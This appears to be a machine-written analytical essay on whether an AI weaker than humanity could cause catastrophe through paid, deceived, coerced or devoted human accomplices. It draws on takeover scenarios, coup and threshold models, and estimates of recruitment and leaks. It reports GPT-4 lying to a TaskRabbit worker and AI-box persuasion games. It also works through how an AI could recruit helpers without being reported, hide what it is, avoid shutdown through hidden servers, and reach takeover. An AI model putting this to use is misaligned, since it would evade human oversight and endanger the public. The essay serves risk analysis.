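# Can an AI far weaker than humanity as a whole cause catastrophe through human accomplices?

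## The assumption under test and the terms it needs

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause, or help cause, mass death, the seizure of a major state, or something worse, up to human extinction. One much-discussed source of this risk is misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. People who take that possibility seriously and people who doubt it have mostly argued about how capable an AI would have to be before its bad aims could ruin the world, and whether any AI will become that capable.

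Much of that argument assumes that an AI is catastrophically dangerous only if it can beat humanity as a whole. If this is true, weaker systems may still cause accidents and crimes, but the worst outcomes have to wait for much stronger ones. If it is false, people are watching for the danger in the wrong place. The obvious way it could be false is that an AI that would lose a contest against everyone might still find some people to work for it, knowingly or not. The harm those people could do depends on what they have access to as much as on how clever the AI is.

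Few writers state the assumption so directly. Holden Karnofsky comes close in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay in which "defeat" means that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky expects to talk past any reader who doubts that AI could do this. The essay's argument relies on the number of AIs and does not require superintelligence, an intellect vastly beyond the human. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. But the essay still compares the total number and resources of AIs with those of humans to assess whether AIs could win. Human allies rent servers and buy property on the AIs' behalf, mostly as a step towards a force large enough to overpower everybody else.

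Sceptics use much the same test. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) reconstructs the standard argument, whose last step involves badly motivated AI systems "capable of taking control over the future from humans", and devotes a group of objections to doubting that they would be superior enough to humans to do so. Grace thinks AI systems that together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably can. A blunter version circulated among researchers around 2020. One critic understood Grace and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to hold that whoever takes over the world needs more power than the rest of the world combined, and so must either start out as something like China or the United States or outgrow everyone else for a while.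 Grace's written list is more guarded than this second-hand summary.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, finds an even stronger premise in the classic arguments of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He points out that they rely heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily, with near-certain success, and by many different routes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise lists "stronger than humans" among the strongest assumptions of the AI-safety canon. So the worried and the unworried disagree much less about whether this is the right test than about whether AI will pass it. Grace's own list contains one exception. In a world where intelligence turns out not to be decisive, Grace imagines AI systems that have no property, votes or pay but remain a constant danger, because they speak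 persuasively and people might willingly give them power.

### Capability and power

Collective human capability is what people and organisations can do together with their tools, including the AI systems they control. It is far greater than any one person's. Grace compares Alice, a stone-age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from inherited knowledge and a society that coordinates. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. The level an AI would have to exceed also rises as people get better tools. An AI that makes pictures far faster than a human of 2015 may hardly beat a human of late 2022 who has an image generator.

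A limited AI is one that would lose to a united and alert humanity, even if it beats experts at some tasks. "Far below humanity" describes its overall power. As of December 2026, AI systems exceed human experts in parts of mathematics and software, and passing the best expert at a single task can mean passing humanity as a whole at that task. Grace explains in a footnote that if several people can solve a maths problem of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, then human society can't solve a ten either, so the first AI to do it has mildly surpassed both the best human and all of humanity. That AI still has no electricity supply or staff of its own. People own the data centres, can revoke its access or cut the power, and can act together against it.

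How well shutdown protects against an AI depends on where its activity takes place. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, regard shutdown as practical and effective for a model running on known infrastructure. It works less well when the process spans several organisations, when essential services depend on the model, or when people have already acted on its outputs. Accomplices are an example of the last case, because a person who has left with instructions can still carry them out after the server is switched off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) attributes human leverage over an AI to control of resources it cannot get elsewhere, and recommends monitoring AI's dependence on humans as well as its capability. One person who secretly rents servers for an AI gives it another source of computing power, which could weaken everyone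 else's leverage over it without making it any more capable.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including through other people's compliance. Capability is skill at tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the difference when asked to define intelligence. Patel's answer, as told in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), was the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and the questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. What such leaders have, Patel concludes, is authority and trust, which get very large numbers of people to collaborate with them. (One reader objected, fairly, that this doesn't make intelligence a weak input to power. Someone with an IQ of 70 would struggle to become president.)

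Sienicki and Sienicki put the same thought in symbols:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Effective power P is a function F of cognitive capability c, autonomy a, access to resources r, delegated authority d, coordination with others k, and the surrounding institutions and controls η. F is unspecified and not claimed to be measurable, so the formula serves as a checklist, which is useful for thinking about accomplices. Tests of AI models mostly measure c. A human helper does not change c but adds to r, d or k by providing, for example, a bank account, a signature, a key to the building or a group of followers. An actor's leverage is the ratio of the effect it achieves to the resources it commands itself, and accomplices are one way to get high leverage.

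Others have drawn reassurance from the same distinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it central to a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they separate "capability and power" to argue that advanced AI will not make human labour superfluous. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do. They may well be right about AI that comes into use through the ordinary channels of procurement, regulation and habit. But if power depends on compliance, an AI with middling skill might have a good deal of power, as plenty of human rulers have, just as a highly skilled one might have little.

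### Grades of catastrophe

Whether a limited AI with human help could cause catastrophe may depend on the size of the catastrophe. Five grades of size are enough to distinguish the answers.

| Grade | Rough meaning | What human help would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Local killing | One death to some hundreds, in one place | Possibly a single person |
| Mass casualties | Thousands to millions of deaths | A small group with rare skills, or an insider with rare access |
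| Global catastrophe | Tens of millions of deaths or more, across continents | An act whose effects spread faster than others can contain them |
| Takeover | Lasting control of a state or of the world by an actor the governed cannot remove | Obedience that continues, from officials, soldiers and police |
| Extinction | No living humans | Help in a project that also kills the helpers |

The death tolls are conventions, and no conclusion here depends on the exact boundaries. Local killing is not a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but it is on the scale because so many of the recorded cases are of that size, and because it is easy to jump from "an AI's words contributed to a death" to a conclusion about millions.

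Takeover is hard to place in the sequence because it need not kill many people. It is also difficult in a different way from mass killing, because a ruler needs help every day from people who have time to change their minds, while a killer needs help only once. Takeovers also vary enormously in extent. Lasting control of one major state would count, but lasting control of the world would be far worse. Sienicki and Sienicki call lasting control of the world permanent human disempowerment and treat it as an endpoint on a par with extinction, though they note that humanity could survive and even prosper under it. Their third endpoint is the irreversible collapse of civilisation, which would be an extreme case of global catastrophe.

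Extinction is the hardest outcome to argue for. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so the argument has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence that one would fail is not evidence that the others would. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an AI need not outperform humans in every domain to become highly consequential, but they state that this does not show that a moderately capable system could bring about an existential outcome. An AI that relies on people faces a further obstacle, because hardly anyone would knowingly help to kill everyone, themselves included. Most of its helpers would have to be unaware of the aim, and the few who knew it would have to be very unusual.

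### Kinds of accomplice

An accomplice is a person whose actions help an AI pursue a harmful course of action, whether or not the person knows it. An unwitting accomplice either does not know the purpose of those actions or does not know that an AI is behind them. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Joshua Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, argues that an AI agent able to hire workers through online labour platforms can use their physical abilities without any advance in robotics. It can have them drive, carry things, meet people and even smell whether food has gone off.

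What gets the person to act is the most useful basis for sorting accomplices. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that influence one another, separates persuasion, deception and coercion by the way each works on the target's decision. Under persuasion the action becomes the target's own preferred course, without lies or threats. The paper draws on the psychology of human influence, so the distinction carries back to people without much strain. With money, loyalty and ambition counted separately, there are five kinds:

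- Paid. On the platform RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people, Krook found an offer for someone to hand a user a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club on 13 February 2026, a harmless errand with the same structure a harmful one would have.
- Deceived. In a safety evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit was asked to solve a test meant to keep bots out, and the model gave the worker a false cover story.
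- Coerced. Karnofsky imagines AIs using threats to win the cooperation of political leaders, or of executives whose companies run large numbers of AIs.
- Devoted. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion of a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, received replies such as "That's very wise", and went to a royal residence with a crossbow, as Krook relates.
- Self-interested. Karnofsky also imagines AIs that tell people they will probably end up in charge and will treat their early helpers better.

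A paid helper does a task for a fee and need not care how things turn out, while a self-interested helper has a stake in the AI's success. People will often fit two descriptions, as with the TaskRabbit worker, who was both hired and deceived. Insiders, people who use their legitimate access to an organisation against its interests, can be accomplices of any kind.

These categories matter most because they suggest what would make a person stop. Someone deceived may stop on learning the truth, and someone under threat may stop once protected. Cutting off the money should stop most paid helpers, and a self-interested helper will reconsider when the AI looks likely to lose. Devotion is harder for outsiders to undo. The law instead distinguishes helpers mainly by what they knew. Under what Krook calls the innocent agent principle, a hired worker's liability depends on that knowledge, so if a crime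 is divided into innocent-looking errands, the people who run them might not be guilty of anything.

### Who directs whom

The term "AI-assisted catastrophe" covers three different situations. In the first, an AI directs people towards its own goal. In the second, people direct the AI, which does as they ask and makes them more dangerous. In the third, neither side intends the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki call roughly these cases AI-driven, AI-enabled and sociotechnical risk, and they warn that the categories overlap.

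The GPT-4 episode shows how easily people mix up the first two. Early press coverage said that the model had spontaneously hired a human and lied to get its way. *AI Finds A Way* explains that the fuller technical report describes heavy human scaffolding, with a researcher suggesting and facilitating the actions. The model did give a false cover story, but the episode is poor evidence that it would have set out to recruit anyone. Chail's case stretches the definition of an accomplice, because the chatbot encouraged a would-be assassin without enlisting him. Krook reports the judge's finding that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but the plan was Chail's, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had any purpose that the Queen's death would have served.

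Harm that nobody intends requires no recruiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes scenarios in which an AI system actively undermines human control from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when a conscientious official acts on an AI's wrong recommendation. The damage depends largely on whether the official works in a brittle institution, one in which a single false input, error or disloyal person can cause a very large failure.

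Only the first situation tests the assumption directly, because there the dangerous aim belongs to the AI. A case in which a terrorist gets useful help from a chatbot is evidence that AI can add to human capability, but not that the same chatbot could find and steer a terrorist. Such evidence still applies in part, because a person may respond to an offer or a threat in the same way whoever is behind it. In one of Krook's scenarios, an AI agent hires workers for an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish. A worker who takes such a job sees a task and a payment, and can't tell whether they came from a criminal, a malfunctioning program or an AI with its own aims.

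## Theoretical arguments about whether a small actor must overpower everyone else

The view that an AI must overpower humanity as a whole to be dangerous rests on three premises: control requires more power than all one's opponents have together, the opponents will unite against a common threat, and they will have good tools of their own, including AI systems. A critic who attributed this view to Grace and Christiano nicknamed it "the China argument". The name suggests a comparison with China, which has more than a billion people and a large army but still can't take over the world, so an AI with much less power than China presumably couldn't either.

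These premises are about control, so even if all three are true, they are reassuring mainly about takeover. An actor that only wants to kill people doesn't need to hold power afterwards or be stronger than everyone who would object.

### The case for the assumption

Grace gives the best reasons for thinking that cleverness alone won't give an AI enough power. People get most of their abilities from the society around them, and an AI that joins that society gets the same technology as everybody else. An AI twice as clever as any human could buy a somewhat larger share of what is already on sale, but it wouldn't get technology that is twice as good. Even that larger share depends on the AI's position in society. A person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, an income, citizenship or a presidency, and people may choose to give AIs none of these. An AI's owner will probably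 receive the pay for its work. Grace allows one small exception: an AI that writes advertisements might slip in something that serves its own aims while still satisfying the client.

Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages in the long run. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is an advantage but not dominance. If one person has more control than another today, Grace knows of no reason why the other's greater intelligence must eventually reverse that. This seems right as a reply to the claim that intelligence always wins. It is weaker evidence about what a determined manipulator could do, since hardly anyone with an IQ of 130 is trying to take over a country.

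People also have good reason not to trust AI systems. Grace points out that employers don't understand an AI's values well enough to predict its behaviour, so using one is a risk even if it turns out to be loyal. The same doubt should deter a potential accomplice who knows an offer comes from an AI. It won't deter someone who thinks the offer comes from a human, so an AI would do better to hide what it is.

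On the premise about tools, Grace imagines a world in which much better advertising soon meets much better resistance to it, and superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defence lawyers. Grace also notes that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would condemn corporations, which pursue goals and can do things far beyond any individual. Corporations haven't destroyed the world, possibly because they consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. An AI that works through accomplices would partly consist of humans too. (The East India Company, which came to rule Bengal, suggests that the reining in doesn't always work.)

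Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by looking at how technologies spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. In a 2026 restatement with Rishi Bommasani, they concede more to the other side, stressing that advanced AI is transformative and taking seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They call the opposing view technological determinism, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics hold it as well as its chief executives.

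How much protection this offers depends on how many people have to agree to the harmful act. One employee can't make a hospital finish a trial early, but an employee with the right access can copy a file or approve a payment in an afternoon, without any slow process of adoption. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a takeover, which requires many offices to cooperate, than to doubt sabotage. Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reforms, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

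They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Recruiting and managing people is among the most open-ended kinds of work, and there is no automatic check on whether a recruit is lying. An AI's record in mathematics might be a poor guide to how well it would run a conspiracy.

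### Compliance and divided opponents

The main reply to the China argument is that power rests on compliance. Most of a president's power depends on soldiers obeying orders, even though the president could never defeat the army in a fight. The strength of an AI's opponents likewise depends largely on people who might change sides or stay at home.

A crude inequality makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose power can be added up, and everyone's together comes to 1. Let a be the AI's own share, h its helpers' share, and u the fraction of the remaining power that people actually use against it. The AI's side then prevails if

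a + h > u(1 − a − h)

If everyone else resists, u is 1 and the AI's side needs more than half of all the power in the world, as the China argument requires. But if the AI has 0.1% of the world's power and its helpers have 5%, its side prevails as long as less than about 5.4% of the remaining power opposes it. So the premise that control takes more power than everyone else combined is true only if everyone else unites, and the argument depends on the premise about unity.

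Opponents might fail to unite because they don't know what is happening or because they fear each other more than the AI. The AI might also make a separate deal with each of them. Suppose a thousand people would each lose the equivalent of $1 million if the AI won, and each person who helps it raises its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. Helping costs each of them an expected $1,000, so an offer of $2,000 looks like a good deal. If all thousand accept, the AI wins after paying $2 million and each of them is about $998,000 worse off, so they would have refused if they had decided as a group.

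The critic of the China argument raises the possibility that humans with AI advisers could fight humans without them, and that the advisers could become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. The critic's evidence is the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, in which small forces found local allies. This scenario is more plausible than a war between robots and humanity, but it requires the AI's opponents to stay divided for a long time. An AI that openly took power would probably give them the best reason they'd ever had to unite, so it would be much safer if it looked like one more human faction.

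The premise about tools can also be disputed, because defensive AI helps only if somebody points it at the right problem and acts on what it finds. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may be correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models. A monitor built on the same model as the AI it watches might have the same blind spot. One reply to Grace adds that keeping AIs poor and without rights works only if they can't use humans as their agents. Enforcing that would require detecting when a powerful person is acting under an AI's blackmail or persuasion, which society can't reliably do today even when the blackmailer is human.

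### Thresholds and coups

If people decide partly by watching each other, a small actor might not need to win them over individually. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point where the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs.

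Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person riots alone, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. In general, the riot stops growing at the first number n for which exactly n people have thresholds of n or less.

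In the second crowd, an AI with a single accomplice willing to go second could turn one rioter into a hundred. But the AI would have to know people's thresholds, and people often don't know their own. Everyone also has to see how many others have already joined, which a secret recruiter wants to hide. The same mechanism can also work against the AI, since a few early resisters can lead the rest to resist.

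The economist Thomas Schelling worked on similar models at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same group can settle into more than one stable outcome, and the suggested applications ranged from jaywalking to bank runs and political revolutions. Cascade models later became popular explanations of the Arab Spring, and *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) criticizes them at length. One problem, already visible in the riot example, is that nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, so one can always find a set afterwards that fits whatever happened. The model explains how a tiny push could have a huge effect, but not how often this happens.

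A coup can work in much the same way if officers care more about ending up on the winning side than about who wins. This makes it a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others will do. Suppose a battalion commander values joining a successful coup at +2 and joining a failed one at −10. Staying loyal is worth −3 if the government falls and 0 if it survives. If the coup's chance of success is p, then

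value of joining = 2p − 10(1 − p)

value of staying loyal = −3p

Joining is better only if p is above two-thirds, so a commander who estimates p at 60% stays in barracks but would join at 70%. If every commander has these payoffs, a rumour that raises their shared estimate from 60% to 70% can make them all join, even though none of them has changed their mind about the government. A convincing broadcast from the president can make them switch back just as quickly.

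Commanders who knew that an AI was behind the coup would have to consider what would happen to them afterwards. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* presents a formal model of trade between an AI and humans. In the model, an AI with enough bargaining power gives the humans only what it must to keep them doing what they do, and once it no longer depends on them, trade can't keep them better off than they would be without it. A commander who accepts this would change the value of victory from +2 to perhaps −3, the same as for a loyalist on the losing side. Joining is then worse than loyalty for every p below 1. The AI would need to persuade its officers that it will go on needing them, or let them think they are following a human.

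### How many people can an AI approach in secret?

Before any cascade or coup, a limited AI has to find its first helpers without getting caught. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of the people it approaches comply, 0.1% report it, and the rest do neither. If people decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it after n approaches is 0.999^n. The last column below gives the chance of escape if the authorities believe only one report in ten.

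| People approached | Expected recruits | Chance of no report | Chance of no believed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 3 | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% | 61% |

An AI that needs three accomplices would probably recruit them before anyone reported it, but one that needs fifty would almost certainly be reported at least once first. This assumes that the people it approaches are ten times as likely to comply as to report it. Among those who do either, each complies with probability 10/11, so the AI gets k recruits before its first report with probability (10/11)^k. That is 75% for three recruits, about 50% for seven and under 1% for fifty. The ratio of the two rates matters more than their size. If both were ten times lower, the AI would have to approach ten times as many people, but these odds would hardly change.

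This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people's responses are independent. Suppose the AI's cover story is equally likely to be perfect, so that nobody reports it, or poor, so that 0.2% of the people approached do. The average reporting rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of making 5,000 approaches without a report rises from 0.7% to about 50%. Dependence can also help the defenders. If the first report leads to a public warning, compliance might fall to 0.1% and reporting might rise to 1%. The next person to either comply or report would then have only a one in eleven chance of being a recruit.

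Believing a report is of limited use unless someone can connect it to others, because a single complaint about a strange job offer doesn't look like much. If nobody sees a pattern until one office has received five reports, the AI has about a 44% chance of making 5,000 approaches undetected. If the AI instead runs ten campaigns of 300 approaches each under different names, and nobody can link them, at least one will almost certainly attract no reports. Once linked, the campaigns amount to 3,000 approaches, with a 5% chance that nobody reports any of them. Defenders' AI could help a great deal here, because searching thousands of complaints for a common origin is tedious work for people.

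An AI can write to a million people and ignore everyone who refuses, but some of those who refuse will report the offer. The argument that it needs only the most willing few is therefore strongest if the AI can tell in advance who is willing. If it approached 30 people from a group in which 10% would comply and 0.1% would report, it could expect three recruits, with a 97% chance that nobody reports it.

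Willing people must also be useful. If only one recruit in fifty has the access the AI needs, finding one takes about 5,000 approaches to the general public, and the chance of no report is back to 0.7%. If the AI approached only people with access, it would need 100 approaches at the original rates and have a 90% chance of no report. But people with sensitive jobs may have been trained in what to report. If 0.1% of them comply and 1% report, the AI has only a 9% chance of recruiting anyone before the first report. An AI needs only "the most willing few" if almost anyone will do, but a task that requires rare access needs someone both willing and well placed, who may not exist.

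### Keeping the secret afterwards

Accomplices can also talk after they have joined. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the derivation in small steps. If each of N conspirators has a chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance that all of them keep quiet for that year is (1 − p)^N. The chance of a leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, and Grimes treats this as the rate at which leaks arrive. The chance of exposure within t years is

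L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The formula gives strange results for huge groups because it caps the yearly rate of exposure at one. Even a conspiracy of the entire human race would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The cap makes almost no difference for small groups.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gives about 4 in a million per person per year. So does the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, with up to 6,700 people over 25 years. The FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure, which favours the conspirators. Even so, to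 keep its risk of exposure below 5%, a group can have at most about 2,500 members over five years, or 1,257 over ten.

At the much higher FBI rate, the five-year limit falls to about 42 people, but fifty people keeping a secret for one year would face only a 1.2% risk of exposure. In the earlier calculation, recruiting those fifty from the public carried a 99.3% chance that someone would report the plot. If these numbers are right, nearly all the risk to a small plot comes from making the offers. That conclusion is uncertain, though, because Grimes's rates come from staff at public agencies, and strangers recently hired by an AI might be far more likely to talk.

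Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip, pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that Grimes had applied a formula for a constant rate of leaks to cases where the number of conspirators changes. The original curves for those cases rose and then fell, but a cumulative chance of exposure can't fall. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes used the proper integral and kept the conclusions, which concerned groups of constant size. For a single event whose participants gradually die off, the corrected risk of exposure passes 5% within ten years at about 1,328 people. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes states that the model treats leaks as independent and memoryless. A conspirator in the model is as likely to talk in the tenth year as in the first, however many others have been caught.

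The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, thinks Grimes's analysis is unsound. Grimes could only sample conspiracies that came to light, and nobody knows how many didn't. This would make conspiracies look more likely to leak than they are. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. For instance, researchers published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, which most conspirators would not do.

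Grimes concedes the possible bias but expects other choices to outweigh it, especially the choice to count whole staffs as conspirators. Hagen criticizes that choice too, but it would make Grimes's leak rate too low. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate per person who knew was about thirty times Grimes's figure. But counting whole staffs also inflates the number of people a conspiracy seems to require. Grimes assumes that a fake moon landing would need all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, while Hagen can imagine a few hundred being enough.

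Several of Hagen's other points matter more for an AI with accomplices. The three whistleblowers, Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, were insiders who found out what others were doing, not conspirators themselves, so an accomplice's colleagues may be as dangerous to a plot as the accomplice. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that some participants don't know they are taking part. An unwitting accomplice has no secret to give away, or only a small piece that means nothing by itself. People also often don't believe leaks. Lloyd Jowers confessed to a small role in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies, and a civil jury agreed, but the government dismissed the matter and the press paid little attention. Hagen uses the case to show that a confession needn't settle the matter, not to prove there was a plot.

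Exposure may come too late in any case. Hagen, following another philosopher, David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. A plan for mass killing might need only a few weeks of secrecy, while a faked moon landing would have to stay secret forever. Ross adds that the argument can't rule out a small conspiracy that starts with all the members it needs. Grimes agrees that real conspiracies probably stay secret because they involve few people, rather than because those people are unusually discreet.

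### A weaker AI needs more help

The number of accomplices an AI needs depends on its abilities. One that can write its own software and manage its own money may need people for only a few physical tasks, while a less capable one has to hire people for the software and finances too. To have an even chance of recruiting three people before anyone reports it, an AI needs people to be about four times as likely to comply as to report. To recruit fifty with the same chance, it needs them to be about 72 times as likely. An AI that needs fifty is probably also worse at judging whom to approach and at keeping its story straight, which is likely to lower its ratio of compliance to reports.

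More helpers also mean more chances for somebody to fail or back out. If three accomplices must all do their part and each is 70% reliable, the plan works about a third of the time, even if nobody reports it. Recruiting spare people improves those odds, but the AI then has to approach more people. Any helper the AI can't replace also has some leverage over it, and could ask for more money or sell the story.

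An AI weak enough for humans to defeat easily would probably need many human helpers, and it would have to find them without alerting everyone else. This is much less of a problem if one well-placed person is enough, or if the helpers see nothing worth reporting in what they are asked to do. The problem is most severe for takeover, which requires officials and soldiers to keep obeying the AI. No AI could recruit that many people in secret, so at some point it would have to act openly and hope that enough of them already expected it to win.

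## Published scenarios in which an AI relies on human help

A scenario is a story about how an AI running on a computer might cause a catastrophe. Writing one out requires deciding who does what, so readers can check whether the steps fit together and which of them need a person. It is much less useful for judging how likely the story is. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), Yudkowsky points out that every added detail makes a story less probable as a whole, yet people often find the more detailed story easier to believe. For example, a plan with five steps that each have an even chance of working would succeed only about 3% of the time, even though each step seems plausible.

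Yudkowsky also gives the usual reply, that a clever AI doesn't have to stick to one plan. With a hundred independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one works is 96%. But the plans in published scenarios aren't independent, because nearly all of them need people to cooperate at some point. Suppose this cooperation is one of the five steps, and it either works for all hundred plans or fails for all of them. Then the AI's chance of success is only 50%, and more plans can't raise it. Scenarios are therefore better for finding out what an AI would need from people than for estimating the probability of disaster.

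### One helper and one gatekeeper

The AI in Yudkowsky's chapter thinks a million times faster than a person but has no quick way of acting on the physical world. It designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories, and finds someone online "who can be paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into combining them. This produces a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to make better ones until it has mature nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week, which at the AI's speed is equivalent to more than 19,000 years of human thinking.

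The only human helper in this story runs one errand, needn't know what it is for, and is of no further use to the AI. The story's plausibility depends mostly on whether a crude molecular machine could be used to build an advanced one. In 2020, AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that couldn't plan, made protein structure prediction routine, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the later steps. The AI is also hardly limited, since it can overpower everyone within days.

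Yudkowsky's chapter calls the risks "relatively mild" if AI turns out to resemble a human genius, because a hostile AI would then be little more dangerous than a hostile human genius. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would stop at that level. The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the harm a hostile genius can do depends heavily on who will work for them.

Yudkowsky had already tried out the persuasion step in 2002, in a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. Some people had proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky replied that a "transhuman" AI would talk someone into releasing it, and offered to play the AI against anyone who couldn't imagine giving in. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours and would win $10 in the first game, and $20 in the second, by refusing to release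 the AI. Both gatekeepers let it out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Other people also took up the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of losing.

A human played the AI, so the games are better evidence about an AI with human powers of persuasion than about the transhuman AI they were meant to represent. They are weak evidence about both, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The five gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in the subject. Even if they had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Gatekeepers who released the pretend AI lost only a bet, and nobody else can check what changed their minds because both players agreed to keep the conversation secret.

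The rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also leave out most of a real organisation's safeguards. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and every right to do so. Yudkowsky proposed variants with a committee, or with several gatekeepers who could each free the AI but had no right to do so alone, and who could tell one another if it approached them secretly. He didn't have time to run these variants, which would have been much more informative. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of persuading each of five people, independently. It succeeds about 8% of the time if all five must agree to release it, but about 99% of the time if any one of them can release it alone. Yudkowsky also mentions that where security is lax, a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone.

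### Helpers who provide a base

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario in which AIs need more human helpers, and for longer. The AIs have roughly human skills, and their main weakness is that people can find their servers and switch them off. To avoid this, they need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run computers and eventually factories. Human allies buy or rent it in their own names, using money and business ideas from the AIs, so the authorities have little reason to look inside. If the authorities do become suspicious, the AIs may by then have enough allies and weapons to deter an attack.

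Karnofsky gives two versions of the story. In one, companies already run hundreds of millions of AIs, which coordinate against their owners. In the other, people have been cautious and run only a few AIs. One of them breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruits a few people, and earns money to rent more computers until its allies are hosting an enormous number of AIs. To outsiders, the operation might look like an investment firm that spends heavily on computing.

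The cautious version is the better test of the assumption because the AI in it starts out limited and uses accomplices to become more powerful. The scenario depends on whether the AI could gain that much power without anyone noticing, and whether it could find people willing to act publicly on its behalf. Karnofsky notes that it might not need many, since customers can usually rent servers without appearing in person. But the more of its own paperwork an AI can handle, the less the scenario involves accomplices.

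Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He argues that people in civil wars often start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. One reader replied that a civil war involves many competing interests, while an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people would have more reason to unite against it. The reader didn't consider this a strong objection, because humanity has a poor record of coordinating on global problems.

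A longer critique sets the story in the likely politics of 2036, the year Karnofsky uses for the arithmetic. At 2021 prices, the computing needed to train the first of these AIs would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. If prices halve every two and a half to four years, the cost in 2036 would be between $160 billion and $740 billion. The critic expects governments to lead and fund such projects, with the United States and China in a race that either might see as a matter of survival.

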